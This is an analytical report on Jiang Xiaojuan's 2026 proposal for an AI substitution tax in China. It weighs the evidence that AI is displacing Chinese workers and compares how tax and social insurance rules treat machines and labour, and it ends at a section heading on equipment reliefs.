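# Jiang Xiaojuan's proposal for an AI tax in China

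## What Jiang Xiaojuan proposed

On 17 June 2026, the Chinese economist Jiang Xiaojuan argued at the Caixin Summer Summit, a conference of the Chinese business news group Caixin, that governments should build stronger social safety nets against job losses from artificial intelligence (AI). She said these might include an "AI substitution tax", a tax connected with AI replacing human workers. Jiang is a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, the executive branch of the Chinese government. News sites and policy analysts outside China took up her suggestion within a week.

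Journalists tend to use "AI tax" for any tax aimed at AI or at the income it produces. A robot tax is an older and narrower idea. It either taxes machines that do work people used to do or removes the tax breaks firms get for buying them. Supporters of these taxes usually point to displacement, which means that people lose jobs or aren't hired because a machine or an AI system does the work.

Jiang spoke about AI and employment several times in 2026, and the new tax was only one of the remedies she suggested. In March she wanted the government to offset job losses from AI with new jobs. She proposed the tax in June. By October she was arguing for changing existing tax rules to favour firms that keep or add staff.

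### Jiang's posts and the standing of the proposal

Jiang took her doctorate in economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, according to *AI for Good*, the blogger aritang's notes on one of her speeches. She later served as deputy secretary-general of the State Council, which the premier heads and to which the ministries answer. The secretary-general and several deputies run the council's daily business, so the post put Jiang close to the centre of economic policy, though in a coordinating role. She has since left it. In November, 一行 (2026) listed her current posts for the news outlet Yicai in *江小涓：AI带来经济增长新动能，还带来便利与平权*: a professorship at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the chair of the National Data Expert Advisory Committee.

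Neither post gives Jiang any power over taxation. The State Council and its ministries make government policy by issuing formal documents, and a new tax would also need legislation. So far, the formal documents on AI have mainly promoted its use. In its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, the State Council set out to speed the spread of AI through almost every industry and area of social life between 2025 and 2035. Under the council's "employment-first" plan for 2026 to 2030, officials are to use AI to create jobs and encourage new businesses (Huang, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*). Unlike these policies, the AI substitution tax is a suggestion by a professor who used to work for the government and still advises it.

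Jiang's advisory role gives her suggestion some weight. Trivium China's briefing *Policy advisors advocate for taxing AI* (2026) lists her among several prominent economists who want AI to bear the cost of the social disruption it causes. Chinese economists had not settled on this view, however. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, surveyed their debate in October and found some discussion of a robot tax on monopoly profits from AI, but also much caution, because such a tax could discourage firms from modernising production. Farquharson also described the State Council's guidelines of 23 October, which asked local governments to be prudent in bringing AI into labour-intensive industries.

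### The speech of 17 June

According to Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026), which appeared the day after the speech, Jiang wanted governments to give priority to safety nets that would soften the coming shock to the labour market, rather than to further direct investment in AI. Her wording leaves room for both, since she objected to governments "just" investing more, and nothing in the report suggests that she wanted the state to stop. Putting safety nets first is still a noticeable departure in a country whose government has made the rapid spread of AI a national programme.

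In the speech, Jiang raised the tax as a possible part of the safety net. People have proposed taxes on automation either to raise money for the workers who lose out or to make replacing them more expensive, so that fewer firms do it. Caixin's summary fits the first purpose better, because a safety net helps people after they have lost their jobs. But the word "substitution" refers to replacing workers, and taxing that would also discourage it, so Jiang may well have had both purposes in mind.

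Jiang expected this wave of technology to be worse for workers than earlier ones. Caixin paraphrased her as saying that past technologies merely assisted people, whereas modern AI can act autonomously, so its effect on jobs is unprecedented. This overstates the difference, because earlier technologies also replaced workers. Power looms put hand weavers out of work, and automatic exchanges did the same to telephone operators. In the November speech that 一行 reported, Jiang herself listed self-service booking in place of the ticket counter among the conveniences of the new technology. That change eliminated clerks' work well before systems could plan and act on their own.

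The claim is easier to defend if it is about range. A loom can only weave cloth, but an AI system that can take a routine office task from request to finished document, with no person handling the steps in between, can do so in a bank, a hospital or a shipping company. Autonomy matters because it removes the human operator that earlier office software still needed. Whether the result is unprecedented depends on how quickly firms adopt such systems and how many new tasks they create for people, neither of which can be inferred from the technology's autonomy.

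Life.ru's *В Китае предложили ввести «налог на ИИ» для защиты работников от автоматизации* (2026), a Russian retelling of the Caixin story, reports that Jiang's speech also proposed that AI companies transfer part of their shares to a state fund, alongside a tax that would apply where AI replaces jobs. Unlike the tax, the share transfer would not require officials to decide which jobs AI has taken, because the state would receive dividends and gain from any rise in the shares' value whether or not the companies' products had put anyone out of work. It would also apply to companies that develop AI but not to those that only use it. The evidence that Jiang proposed the share transfer is weaker than the evidence for the tax, because it comes from a translation of a summary, while Caixin is the direct source for the tax.

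According to Life.ru, Jiang also said that some people were already feeling the effects. Hiring for entry-level and mid-level office jobs had slowed in the United States, and in China falling employment had hit graduates of middle-ranking universities hardest. Both observations concern people whom firms don't hire, which makes substitution harder to tax, because a company that doesn't replace retiring clerks leaves almost no record of it, while one that dismisses clerks does.

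### Textile workers and office workers

Jiang explained her reasoning more fully at the Fangtang forum, organised by a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Caixin's *江小涓：AI时代新旧岗位再就业接口不畅，应加大救济力度* (2026) reported her remarks on 26 June, with her call for more generous relief in the headline. She discussed what happens to people after a layoff, using the textile industry as her example.

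When China moved into advanced manufacturing, the textile industry declined and mills laid off workers. The decline was confined to one industry, and much mill work resembled work in others, so laid-off workers could find similar jobs elsewhere, though with a new employer and perhaps in a different post. In Jiang's term, there was still an "interface" between the old job and the next one.

In Jiang's account, AI, by contrast, replaces a type of job across all industries at the same time, so workers who lose that job in one industry cannot find it in another. New jobs do appear, but they require entirely different knowledge and skills, so dismissed workers cannot move into those either. Jiang made an exception for people with highly specialised skills.

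This argument is better than the one about autonomy because it includes a mechanism and a reason why ordinary unemployment support might fail. A benefit that lasts some months suits someone looking for another job of the same kind, but it does much less for a bookkeeper when every industry in the country is cutting bookkeepers. The bookkeeper needs support for as long as it takes to learn another occupation, and someone has to pay for the training too. Jiang's call for more relief follows fairly directly from her premises.

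Jiang's premises are open to doubt. The first is that AI shrinks the same job in all industries at about the same time. In October, Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that the use of AI varies between industries, between firms, over time and even between steps in the same chain of work (亓, 2026, *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期*). If that is right, an office worker dismissed by an early adopter may find the same job with an employer that has not yet caught up. Such moves would become harder only gradually, which would give governments some time to prepare. Cai likewise called the present a brief quiet period in which to get policies ready. But if the slower firms eventually adopt the same systems, uneven adoption only postpones the problem Jiang describes.

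Her other premise, that new jobs demand wholly different skills, fits badly with an example she gave in October. She said that AI had cut employment in traditional long-form film and television production, but that short dramas, made in large numbers for small audiences, had taken on more people than long-form production had lost. Short dramas also need people who can write, shoot and edit. Employment totals alone don't show who took the new jobs. If many of those who lost work in long-form production moved to short dramas, her premise doesn't hold in that industry. If the jobs went mainly to newcomers, her argument survives, and the rise in total employment hides a group of experienced workers with nowhere to go.

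At the Fangtang forum Jiang spoke of layoffs across all posts, but in October she said the effect on jobs was still concentrated in support work and repetitive, predictable office jobs, with junior white-collar posts the most affected. The textile comparison fits that smaller group fairly well, because junior office jobs are similar across industries, but it is weaker for the labour market as a whole.

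### A tax or a fee

According to Caixin's summary of the Fangtang remarks, Jiang recommended that China explore new taxes or a compensation fee related to AI substitution, and better balance the tax burdens on capital and labour. Capital here means firms' machines, software and other assets, and the profits these earn. Labour means wages and whatever the state collects on them.

The first recommendation is to explore an "AI substitution tax", meaning to study it and perhaps try it somewhere, rather than to enact it. The alternative is a "compensation" fee. A fee is usually tied more closely to a purpose or service than a tax, whose revenue normally goes into the general budget for the government to spend on anything. "Compensation" also implies payment for harm done. The obvious recipients would be the workers harmed, though Jiang did not say so explicitly in any published account of her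 remarks.

The openly published accounts of the June speeches also give no tax rate, tax base (what the state would charge the tax on) or payer, and no rule reserving the revenue for displaced workers. Suppose an insurance company buys an AI service from a software developer and closes the department that handles simple claims. The state could charge the insurer a sum based on the wages it no longer pays. It could tax the price of the AI service, which would also affect customers who had dismissed nobody. Or it could tax the developer's profits, in which case the insurer's decision to close the department would not change the bill. Each of these could be called an AI tax, but the burden would fall on different people. Jiang has not publicly chosen among them, so anyone estimating how much her tax would raise or whom it would hurt has to supply the design themselves.

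The second recommendation, a better balance between capital and labour, could turn out to be the more far-reaching. The government could achieve it without a new tax, by withdrawing reliefs for equipment, lowering the charges on employment, or both. Nobody would have to prove that AI took a particular job, because the rules would apply to machines and workers in general. Caixin's summary does not state which way the balance should move, but Jiang made that clear four months later.

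### From Boao to the Bund Summit

Jiang was concerned about safety nets before proposing the tax. In a speech in Chongqing on 7 March 2026, as summarised by aritang, Jiang judged AI by three standards: whether it makes the economy more efficient and distributes the gains fairly, whether it brings people benefits that economic statistics miss, and whether the public consents to changes that may be irreversible. Jiang thought AI did well on efficiency but badly on fairness, because wealth was going to a small number of innovators while displacement fell hardest on workers with low and middle incomes. Jiang wanted the government to match labour-displacing AI with new jobs and to strengthen the safety net for the long term. Aritang's notes on the speech do not mention a tax.

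Jiang had taken a sharper line a year earlier, in March 2025, at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. Ji, in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’*, reported her view that uses of AI which neither improve a service nor help the environment, but "simply replace human labour", need careful scrutiny. She added that the state could not leave the deployment of AI entirely to the market and must step in when technology causes extreme harm to people. Ji presented the call for "red lines", or government limits on the use of AI, as one that advisers at the forum shared, but the explicit proposal came from Xue Lan, who directs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University. In the remarks Ji quoted, Jiang did not call for a ban.

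In May 2026 she put more weight on leaving AI room to develop. At a finance forum in Chengdu on 18 May, according to Tsinghua PBCSF (2026), the finance school that organised it, Jiang supported strict preventive rules for matters that seriously endanger the state and society. Elsewhere she preferred responsive regulation, in which the authorities act only after a problem appears. She argued that nobody could predict the technology's direction, and that developers who need users have good reason to correct themselves when the public objects. That reasoning is plausible for privacy or safety, where the people harmed are often the customers, but it works poorly for job displacement. A firm that replaces its staff to save money may please its customers with lower prices, and the dismissed workers cannot put pressure on it by withholding purchases. A tax or a fee would address this problem rather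 well, since it lets a firm go ahead with AI but makes it pay towards a cost that otherwise falls on others. Jiang did not connect the May and June speeches in this way, but the two positions are compatible.

By the autumn her tone was calmer. On 20 October she joined a panel at the Bund Summit, a conference in Shanghai, with Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank, and the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Sina Finance's *江小涓谈AI对就业的影响* (2026) reports her judgement that AI's effect on employment is not yet very severe and that large-scale direct layoffs have not appeared. This is consistent with her June speech, in which the shock still lay ahead, and she expected the effects to continue, but it weakens the case for acting quickly. It is also hard to reconcile with her Fangtang remarks, in which she had described layoffs across every kind of post as already happening.

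Jiang's tax argument in October concerned China's existing rules. She said that firms that buy equipment can get refunds of value-added tax (VAT) and other reliefs, while firms that hire workers have no stable incentive of the same kind. Firms add VAT to their sales at each stage of production, and subtract the VAT they have paid on purchases from the VAT they owe on sales. This deduction is called the input VAT credit. At an illustrative rate of 10%, a company that buys a machine for 1 million yuan pays another 100,000 yuan in VAT, which it later recovers through the credit or as a refund. If it spends the same million on wages, it pays no VAT on them and has nothing to reclaim. The example does not show how far the rules tilt firms towards machines, because the credit only returns tax that the firm has already paid.

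Employers also pay social insurance contributions on their workers' wages, but not on machines. These compulsory contributions, shared between employers and workers, fund pensions, health care, unemployment benefit and other cover. Jiang concluded that replacing people with machines and AI was a natural trend, but that tax rules should favour firms that keep jobs stable or create more of them. 常 (2026), in *周小川、Jason FURMAN等共话AI产生的宏观影响*, similarly reported from the panel for the Shanghai Securities News that the tax system should do more to encourage firms to employ people. Zhou, on the same panel, wanted prices to guide the adjustment and warned against relying too much on administrative measures. A change in tax rules is arguably closer to that advice than permits or bans would be, since it works by changing what firms pay.

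Jiang also returned to the safety net, particularly for flexible workers, such as couriers, drivers and freelancers, who have no standard employment contract. Cai Fang explained at the same summit that China built its labour protections and social security around the employer, but a growing share of people now work outside that arrangement. Office workers who lose their jobs and turn to deliveries may therefore lose much of their protection when they need it most. Jiang said the government was preparing more flexible relief for the unemployed and paying close attention to cover for flexible workers. She presented social security as part of a structural adjustment of the whole economy, and her main example of that adjustment was the tax system.

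Neither account of the Bund Summit panel mentions the new tax. Nor does 一行's report of Jiang's speech on 6 November at a trade forum in Shanghai, but that speech was about what AI does for consumers, and the report doesn't mention job losses either. This is weak evidence that she has dropped the idea, because reporters condense panel discussions heavily and her October argument is recognisably the second of the two recommendations she made at the Fangtang forum. Her emphasis did shift, however, from charging firms for replacing workers to rewarding firms for employing them.

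An AI substitution tax would raise money that the state could spend on displaced workers. Tax relief for employers would cost the state money unless it recovered the loss by taxing capital more heavily, and the wider safety net that Jiang has called for since March 2026 would still need funding. Farquharson found that Chinese proposals for financing better social security mostly rely on VAT revenue, which new VAT reliefs for hiring would reduce.

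## How to tell whether AI is displacing workers in China

Nine days after Jiang proposed her tax, Caixin published *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), an interview with Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University who saw no wave of layoffs. Zhang said employment and unemployment rates were stable because companies preferred freezing or cutting outside recruitment to dismissing existing staff. Many workers dismissed in small layoffs soon found other jobs, but people looking for a first job lost out.

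Layoff counts miss displacement that happens when companies don't replace workers who leave. A company with ten junior accountants may not replace three who leave over two years, and the three graduates who would have had those jobs are still looking for work.

### What to count

Even layoffs, the most visible sign of displacement, are hard to interpret. In ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), the programmer Fei Zhaojun recalls his boss asking whether AI could soon replace humans in coding. Two weeks later, the Beijing company dismissed Fei and about 160 colleagues. AI probably played a part, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of them would have lost their jobs anyway. Global Neighbours' *In Depth* attributes Chinese layoffs mainly to falling revenue and the slow economy, and says AI lets strained companies keep up their output with fewer people.

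An employer may leave a post unfilled because nobody suitable applies or because software now does the work, and only the second is displacement. Data on applications help to distinguish the two. Zhang and Li (2025), in *How is AI reshaping the employment market*, compared the periods before and after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In occupations where AI can do much of the work, applications rose, while employers replied to a smaller share of them. A shortage of candidates would have had the opposite effect. Researchers also have to separate vacancies by the experience they require, because recruitment totals can hide a freeze on hiring beginners. For example, a firm may hire one experienced analyst in place of two trainees.

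Pay can fall even where jobs survive. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told ABC News that translation paid less than half of what it had years ago. Other workers move to worse jobs. Cai noted in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment* that unemployment surveys count anyone with at least an hour of paid work in the past week as employed, so an editor who switches to delivering meals isn't counted as unemployed. To detect that switch, statisticians would have to follow the same people from job to job and record their hours, income and insurance.

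All of these signs can have causes other than AI. Researchers therefore compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, before and after the technology arrived, and try to rule out other causes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) did this for the United States, and the pattern it had found remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for interest rates and remote work. They still wrote that they could not say definitively whether AI was the cause. Knowing the cause matters more for a substitution tax than for a safety net, because an unemployed clerk needs an income whatever ended the job, but a firm that cut staff for lack of orders can fairly object to being taxed for replacing them with AI.

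### Exposure and the figure of 70 million

Most of the alarming numbers about AI and work measure exposure, or how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Researchers break an occupation into tasks, rate how well AI could perform each one and combine the ratings into a score. Many have used American job descriptions, although an administrative assistant in China may do quite different work from one in the United States.

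*人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, 2026) describes a Chinese index of occupations' exposure to AI that Zhang Dandan and colleagues built in 2025. The team matched the duties in about 1.25 million job advertisements, posted on the large recruitment site Zhaopin between January 2018 and May 2024, to a list of 2,087 work activities. They then used an AI tool to score how likely a language model was to take over each activity. The index was close to an American one. In the talk *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work*, Zhang (2025) put accountants, auditors, editors and programmers among the most exposed occupations, and cleaners, porters, restaurant chefs and dishwashers among the least.

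A high score doesn't mean the job will disappear. Li and Wang explain this with a model by Hampole and colleagues, in which demand for an occupation falls as AI takes over more of its important tasks. The fall is smaller if AI affects only a few tasks, because workers can shift their time to the others. A firm that becomes more productive may also sell more and need more staff.

Java programmers and telephone customer service agents are both highly exposed to AI, according to a ShanghaiTech University study reported in Yicai Global's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market*. A language model can handle an agent's scripts, order entry and standard answers with no person involved, and recruitment of agents keeps shrinking. AI can also write basic code, but the study found programmers' situation vastly different because it rated occupations on how far people complement AI as well as on what AI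 can do.

Cost also matters, because where wages are low, people may go on doing a task for years after AI becomes able to do it. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese wages with the cost of having AI do each basic task to estimate the pace of adoption up to 2050. Their study, *How and when will AI impact the economy*, was written for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

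The most quoted Chinese figure, 70 million jobs, is an estimate of this kind. It circulated in June 2026 with coverage of an editorial urging regulators to protect labour rights as AI spreads, published in Workers' Daily, the newspaper of China's official trade union federation. *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the figure to the bank Citigroup. Yu Xiangrong, Citi's chief China economist, had given it two months earlier on the bank's podcast, in the episode *China's AI-Driven New Economy* (Citi, 2026). Yu said that around 30% of employment in China was highly exposed to AI and that, "out of that", about 9.6%, or around 70 million jobs, could be at risk of displacement.

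The 70 million jobs that Citi considers at risk are 9.6% of about 730 million, which is roughly China's entire workforce. Citi therefore treats nearly a third of all jobs as highly exposed, and about a third of those as at risk. Taken literally, Yu's wording applies the 9.6% only to the exposed 30%, which would be about 3% of all employment, or some 21 million jobs.

The figure of 70 million counts jobs that AI might displace, without giving a date or subtracting new jobs. Citi's own *AI Transition* (2026) described the effects on the labour market as still "largely potential rather than realized", because people mostly used AI on their own initiative and employers had rarely introduced it formally. That judgement rests on a survey of 1,800 people about their chatbot use, which is rather indirect evidence of what employers are doing.

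### What employers advertised

Job advertisements provide the most detailed evidence so far. He Qin and Li Xinyue (2026), in *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化*, studied a sample of Zhaopin advertisements from 2022 and 2023, treating the release of ChatGPT as a sudden shock. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in recruitment for occupations highly exposed to AI with the change for less exposed ones, so anything that affects all occupations equally cancels out. They took exposure scores from an American index, used software to match Chinese job titles to it, and checked 389 doubtful occupations by hand. They measured recruitment by the number of staff sought in each advertisement. After cleaning the data, they had 7,339 observations.

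Recruitment fell by 13% for each additional point on the exposure index. One point is a large difference, since routine office jobs averaged 1.35 and routine manual jobs −0.15. Recruitment fell by 20% per point in routine occupations overall and by 7% in non-routine ones. It fell by about 25% per point in both routine office jobs and analytical jobs such as industry research. He and Li found no clear change in manual jobs, or in work that depends on negotiation, counselling or senior management.

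The results also fit Zhang's account of a freeze on hiring beginners. In routine occupations, the fall was about 25% per point where employers asked for less than a year's experience, and close to zero where they asked for more. Advertised pay rose by about 6% per point, and more people applied for each opening.

Average advertised pay can rise even when workers are no better off, because it goes up if firms stop advertising low-paid junior posts. In *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026) compared listed companies' job advertisements from the year before and the year after Chinese language models came out. They found that the models had raised both the pay that employers offered and the education and experience they required. Graduates who lack the required experience don't benefit from the higher pay.

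The end of China's Covid restrictions could also explain He and Li's results. China lifted most restrictions in December 2022, the month their "after" period begins. Restaurants, hotels and shops then recovered, and they employ many people in jobs that AI can hardly do. If they increased hiring faster than offices did, occupations exposed to AI would have fallen behind even without AI. Reopening could also explain the gap between beginners and experienced applicants, because restaurants hire many beginners.

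He and Li allowed for the release dates of other AI models and for lasting differences between industries in each province, but neither adjustment accounts for another change that began in December 2022 and helped some occupations more than others. They found no divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations before then, but only about a fifth of their observations date from that period, so this test is weak. They also counted the staff sought in each advertisement, so an employer who stopped advertising altogether would drop out of the data.

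ShanghaiTech University's *AI 时代的中国劳动力市场* (2026) covers a longer period with a much larger data set of 743 million job advertisements, dating from 2022 to April 2026 and sorted into 1,267 occupations. It estimates a cumulative shortfall in recruitment for exposed occupations relative to the least exposed group, mainly in entry-level and mid-level posts. Four years of data make the result less dependent on what happened in one month of 2022. Even so, ShanghaiTech presents the findings as descriptive and warns against generalizing them to the whole country, since recruitment sites cover office work and big cities better than manual work and small towns.

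Zhaopin's own figures show a similar pattern. Global Neighbours reports that in the first quarter of 2026, demand for staff was 29% lower than a year earlier in editing, 23% lower in customer service and 21% lower in visual design, while demand for people with language-model skills rose by 73%. These year-on-year changes are not adjusted for any effect of the weak economy on recruitment.

Taken together, the job advertisements are reasonable evidence that AI has reduced the hiring of beginners for routine office work, but much weaker evidence of how many people are out of work because of it.

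### Unemployment among the young

In March 2026, unemployment was close to 17% among people aged 16 to 24 and 7.7% among those aged 25 to 29, according to The Star's *Unemployment spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads* (2026). The rate for the older group was up from 7.2% a year earlier and was the highest since China's statistics bureau began reporting it separately, a little over two years before. The overall rate was 5.4%, the highest in a year.

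The rise in unemployment among people in their late twenties is what one would expect if firms had stopped hiring juniors. But unemployment rose in almost every part of the labour market that month, which suggests a more general cause. The Lunar New Year fell late, and the war in Iran had raised costs and disrupted hiring plans. Yang reported in *AI ‘collusion’ forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots* that Ekkehard Ernst, the ILO's chief macroeconomist, blamed youth unemployment mostly on the economic slowdown rather than on AI.

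The timing supports Ernst. According to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*, youth unemployment peaked at 21.3% in mid-2023. Few Chinese employers could have reorganised their work around language models by then, so the problem is clearly older than AI. The bureau has since changed its method, so the 2023 peak and the March 2026 figure are not directly comparable.

Stable unemployment would not prove that AI is harmless, because many migrant workers who lose a job return to the countryside and drop out of the statistics. Gig work, which The Star puts at nearly half of urban jobs, absorbs others. Young people also settle for jobs that require less education than they have. *人工智能大语言模型技术影响下的劳动力市场求职错配情况报告* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1.62 million pairings of applicants and jobs on Zhaopin between January 2021 and July 2025. Where the employer seemed likely to hire, almost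 60% of applicants had more education than the job required, and people aged 16 to 24 were among the groups most often overeducated for the job.

Zhang and Li found that after ChatGPT appeared, that mismatch eased in the occupations most exposed to AI, so AI is not obviously the cause. The mismatch may have eased because job advertisements became clearer and requirements rose. This helps well-qualified applicants, but higher requirements also keep some beginners out.

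### Film crews and short dramas

Jiang gave figures for her October example from film and television. According to Sina Finance, she said employment in films and series had shrunk from 1.3 million to 700,000 as AI replaced much of traditional production, while short dramas had created more than 1 million jobs. On these figures, the net gain was more than 400,000 jobs.

Those totals don't show how many of the 600,000 moved into short dramas, or what the cause was. Viewers switching from series to short dramas would have reduced employment in long-form production even without AI. Sina Finance's account gives no dates or source for the numbers, so it is hard to separate that effect from AI's.

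Jiang saw the growth as widely shared, because ordinary people could now make dramas for a few thousand or ten thousand viewers and earn something from them. This opens the industry to newcomers, but an audience of that size is unlikely to provide a full salary, let alone a pension. A head count also counts a creator with occasional earnings the same as a camera operator on a permanent contract. If many of the new jobs bring only occasional earnings, total pay in the industry could have fallen while employment rose.

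The new jobs don't look very secure either. Chinese media reports cited by ABC News say the number of live-action short dramas fell by about 75% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, as producers turned to AI-generated ones. Global Neighbours reports that Xia Xue's company made that switch and dismissed its entire Beijing operations team. Xia had already retrained as an AI video editor, but she lost her job anyway because the tools had become simple enough for the company to hire less experienced people for less pay. Farquharson adds that there are too many AI short dramas, that audiences have reacted against them, and that young people on social media doubt whether such work will last.

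Xia's case is relevant to Jiang's argument about re-employment because Xia moved from the old kind of production to the new one, as advocates of retraining recommend, and was still displaced.

### Robots, and Jiang's claim about all industries

An earlier wave of automation in Chinese factories offers some comparison. Economists used the 2014 to 2022 rounds of the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that follows the same people over time, to relate workers' incomes to how routine their tasks were and to imports of industrial robots. They found that automation lowered the incomes of people in routine jobs, with the largest losses among older and better-educated workers. People in routine jobs were also more likely to move into a higher-status occupation, though many started from a low position and did not necessarily end up better off.

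Much of the damage was therefore to pay, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure. The same may happen with AI, and anyone who judged the case for a substitution tax by job losses alone would miss it. AI's effects may also be worse than the earlier experience suggests, because workers who left the factories could find jobs in services, and Yu points out in the Citi podcast that services are now under pressure from AI as well. Driving could also become a less reliable fallback, since Yu expects that robotaxis, if deployed at scale, could affect more than 10 million drivers.

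Jiang goes further and argues that AI removes the same type of job in all industries at once. Results from He and Li allow a rough test of this. In routine occupations, recruitment fell by about 21% per point of exposure at private companies but did not measurably fall at state-owned ones. It fell by about 24% in traditional industries but hardly at all in new ones such as information technology, biotechnology and new energy. So in 2022 and 2023, a clerk whom one employer no longer wanted could still look for similar work elsewhere in the economy. This is closer to Cai Fang's view that AI spreads unevenly.

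Jiang's claim may describe 2026 better than those years. The share of industrial enterprises using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by ABC News. If adoption continues at close to that pace, employers that still need clerks will soon be scarce. But Zhang said as late as June that many dismissed workers were finding new jobs quickly, which would hardly be possible if every industry had already stopped hiring them.

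The best test would be to follow dismissed clerks, editors and phone agents and count how many find the same work in another industry, how many change occupation and how many end up delivering parcels. Job advertisements cannot show this because they describe jobs, not the people who fill them.

### New jobs and how soon they come

Theory and some data support economists who expect AI to create enough new work. Li and Wang describe a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which the economy consists of a range of tasks. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest, up to the newest tasks at *N*. In the simplest version, the share of income that goes to labour is *N* − *I*. Automation raises *I* and the invention of new tasks raises *N*, so labour's share grows only if *N* rises faster than *I*.

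New tasks are appearing. AI-related roles made up about 26.2% of the openings that China's "new economy" companies posted in the first two months of 2026, up from 2.3% a year earlier, according to figures from the job site Maimai in Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026). Part of this rise probably comes from employers adding "AI" to the titles of jobs they would have advertised anyway. The boom has not improved the graduate job market as a whole. In Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), a careers adviser at a leading university in eastern China said that both recruitment and average salaries that spring were worse than in the two previous years.

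PKU BiMBA, a business school at Peking University, reports research in which listed companies increased both revenue and staff by adopting AI. However, companies that were already expanding may have been the most likely to adopt it. They may also have taken business from competitors that then cut staff.

The most optimistic forecast comes from PwC's *The net impact of AI and related technologies on jobs in China*, which estimated that AI, robots and similar technologies could displace around 26% of existing Chinese jobs between 2017 and 2037 but add about 90 million jobs overall, because higher productivity would raise incomes and spending. PwC made this forecast before language models began to do office work, and much of it depends on people spending the gains. Huang Yiping, dean of the National School of Development at Peking University, warned at a forum in September that AI could strengthen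 supply while holding back wages and therefore demand, as Xu (2026) reported in *AI新经济开始了？*.

Much of the disagreement at that forum was about timing. Lu Ming argued that AI replaces abilities rather than jobs or occupations, and that understanding, communication and judgement will become more valuable. Another economist, Xing Ziqiang, replied in effect that workers can still be hurt before new jobs appear. AI may spread much faster than industrial revolution technologies did, so it could erode existing jobs, beginning with entry-level ones, before there are enough new ones. Huang recalled that British workers' wages stagnated for a long time during the industrial revolution even as output grew rapidly.

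Some of the new occupations are still small and not very attractive. China's seven official data-labelling centres, where people prepare the material that AI models learn from, had 85,000 workers in September 2025, according to a government figure that Li and Wang cite. By Jiang's count, film and series production lost 600,000 jobs, about seven times as many. Farquharson found people on social media complaining that such work is repetitive and badly paid, and that employers don't value the training certificates that go with it.

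Cai expects the gap between losing an old job and getting a new one to widen. He wrote in 2024 that the people who get the new jobs are usually not those who lost the old ones, and often not even from the same generation. A 50-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job in 2027 will gain little from an occupation that emerges ten years later, even if it eventually employs many people.

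## How China taxes machines and workers

If AI is already reducing the hiring of beginners, taxes may be part of the reason. Jiang argued in October that Chinese rules reward firms for buying equipment and offer nothing as dependable for hiring. She is right that the rules favour machines, but most of the difference comes from employers' social insurance contributions, and little from the VAT refunds she gave as her example.

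### One task, done two ways

Suppose a company can do a task with a machine priced at 100,000 yuan before VAT, or with workers whose wages total 100,000 yuan. VAT on equipment is 13%, so the company pays 113,000 yuan for the machine, then subtracts 13,000 yuan from the VAT it owes on its own sales. The machine therefore costs the company 100,000 yuan, the same as the wages.

If the company sells goods for 300,000 yuan, it collects 39,000 yuan of VAT from its customers. If workers do the task, it sends all of that to the tax office. If it buys the machine, it sends only 26,000 yuan, because it has already paid the other 13,000 yuan to the machine's seller. A manager who looks only at the company's tax return may wrongly conclude that the state pays firms to buy machines.

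Employer contributions do create a difference. Employers pay 16% of wages into the pension system, and health, unemployment and work-injury insurance bring the total to roughly a quarter of wages in many large cities. The table assumes contributions of 25% of wages and the standard 25% tax on company profits.

| Yuan | Machine | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Price or wages | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| VAT paid to the seller | 13,000 | 0 |
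| VAT recovered | −13,000 | 0 |
| Employer contributions | 0 | 25,000 |
| Cost before profit tax | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| Profit tax saved, if the company deducts the cost at once | −25,000 | −31,250 |
| Final cost | 75,000 | 93,750 |

The profit tax line depends on accelerated depreciation. Companies deduct wages from taxable profit in the year they pay them, but normally have to spread the cost of production machinery over at least ten years, and later deductions are worth less. At an interest rate of 5%, ten yearly deductions would save the company about 20,300 yuan in today's money, bringing the machine's cost to about 79,700 yuan. Until the end of 2027, however, companies can immediately deduct the full cost of equipment priced at up to 5 million yuan apiece, which saves about an extra 4,700 yuan on this machine. For servers and other electronic equipment, which companies can ordinarily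 write off over three years, the extra saving is only about 1,200 yuan.

Immediate deduction therefore gives machines the same tax treatment as wages, so the machine's entire cost advantage in this example comes from social insurance contributions. Without them, the workers would also cost 75,000 yuan, and a machine deducted over ten years would cost more than the workers.

Firms generally owe social insurance contributions even when they make losses, notes Liu Zuo, a former head of the State Taxation Administration's research institute, in an article translated by Zhao and Jia (2026) as *Liu Zuo: China should not rush to raise its tax burden*. A loss-making firm can't benefit from a deduction from profit until it has profits again. By Liu's figures, social insurance contributions came to 8.83 trillion yuan in 2024, about a third more than VAT, the country's largest tax.

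A firm can also avoid contributions by replacing employees with flexible workers. It may then pay none at all, and labour again costs 100,000 yuan. High contributions thus encourage firms to move people out of regular jobs as well as to automate. Jiang was worried about how weakly people in irregular work are protected.

### Reliefs for equipment, software and research

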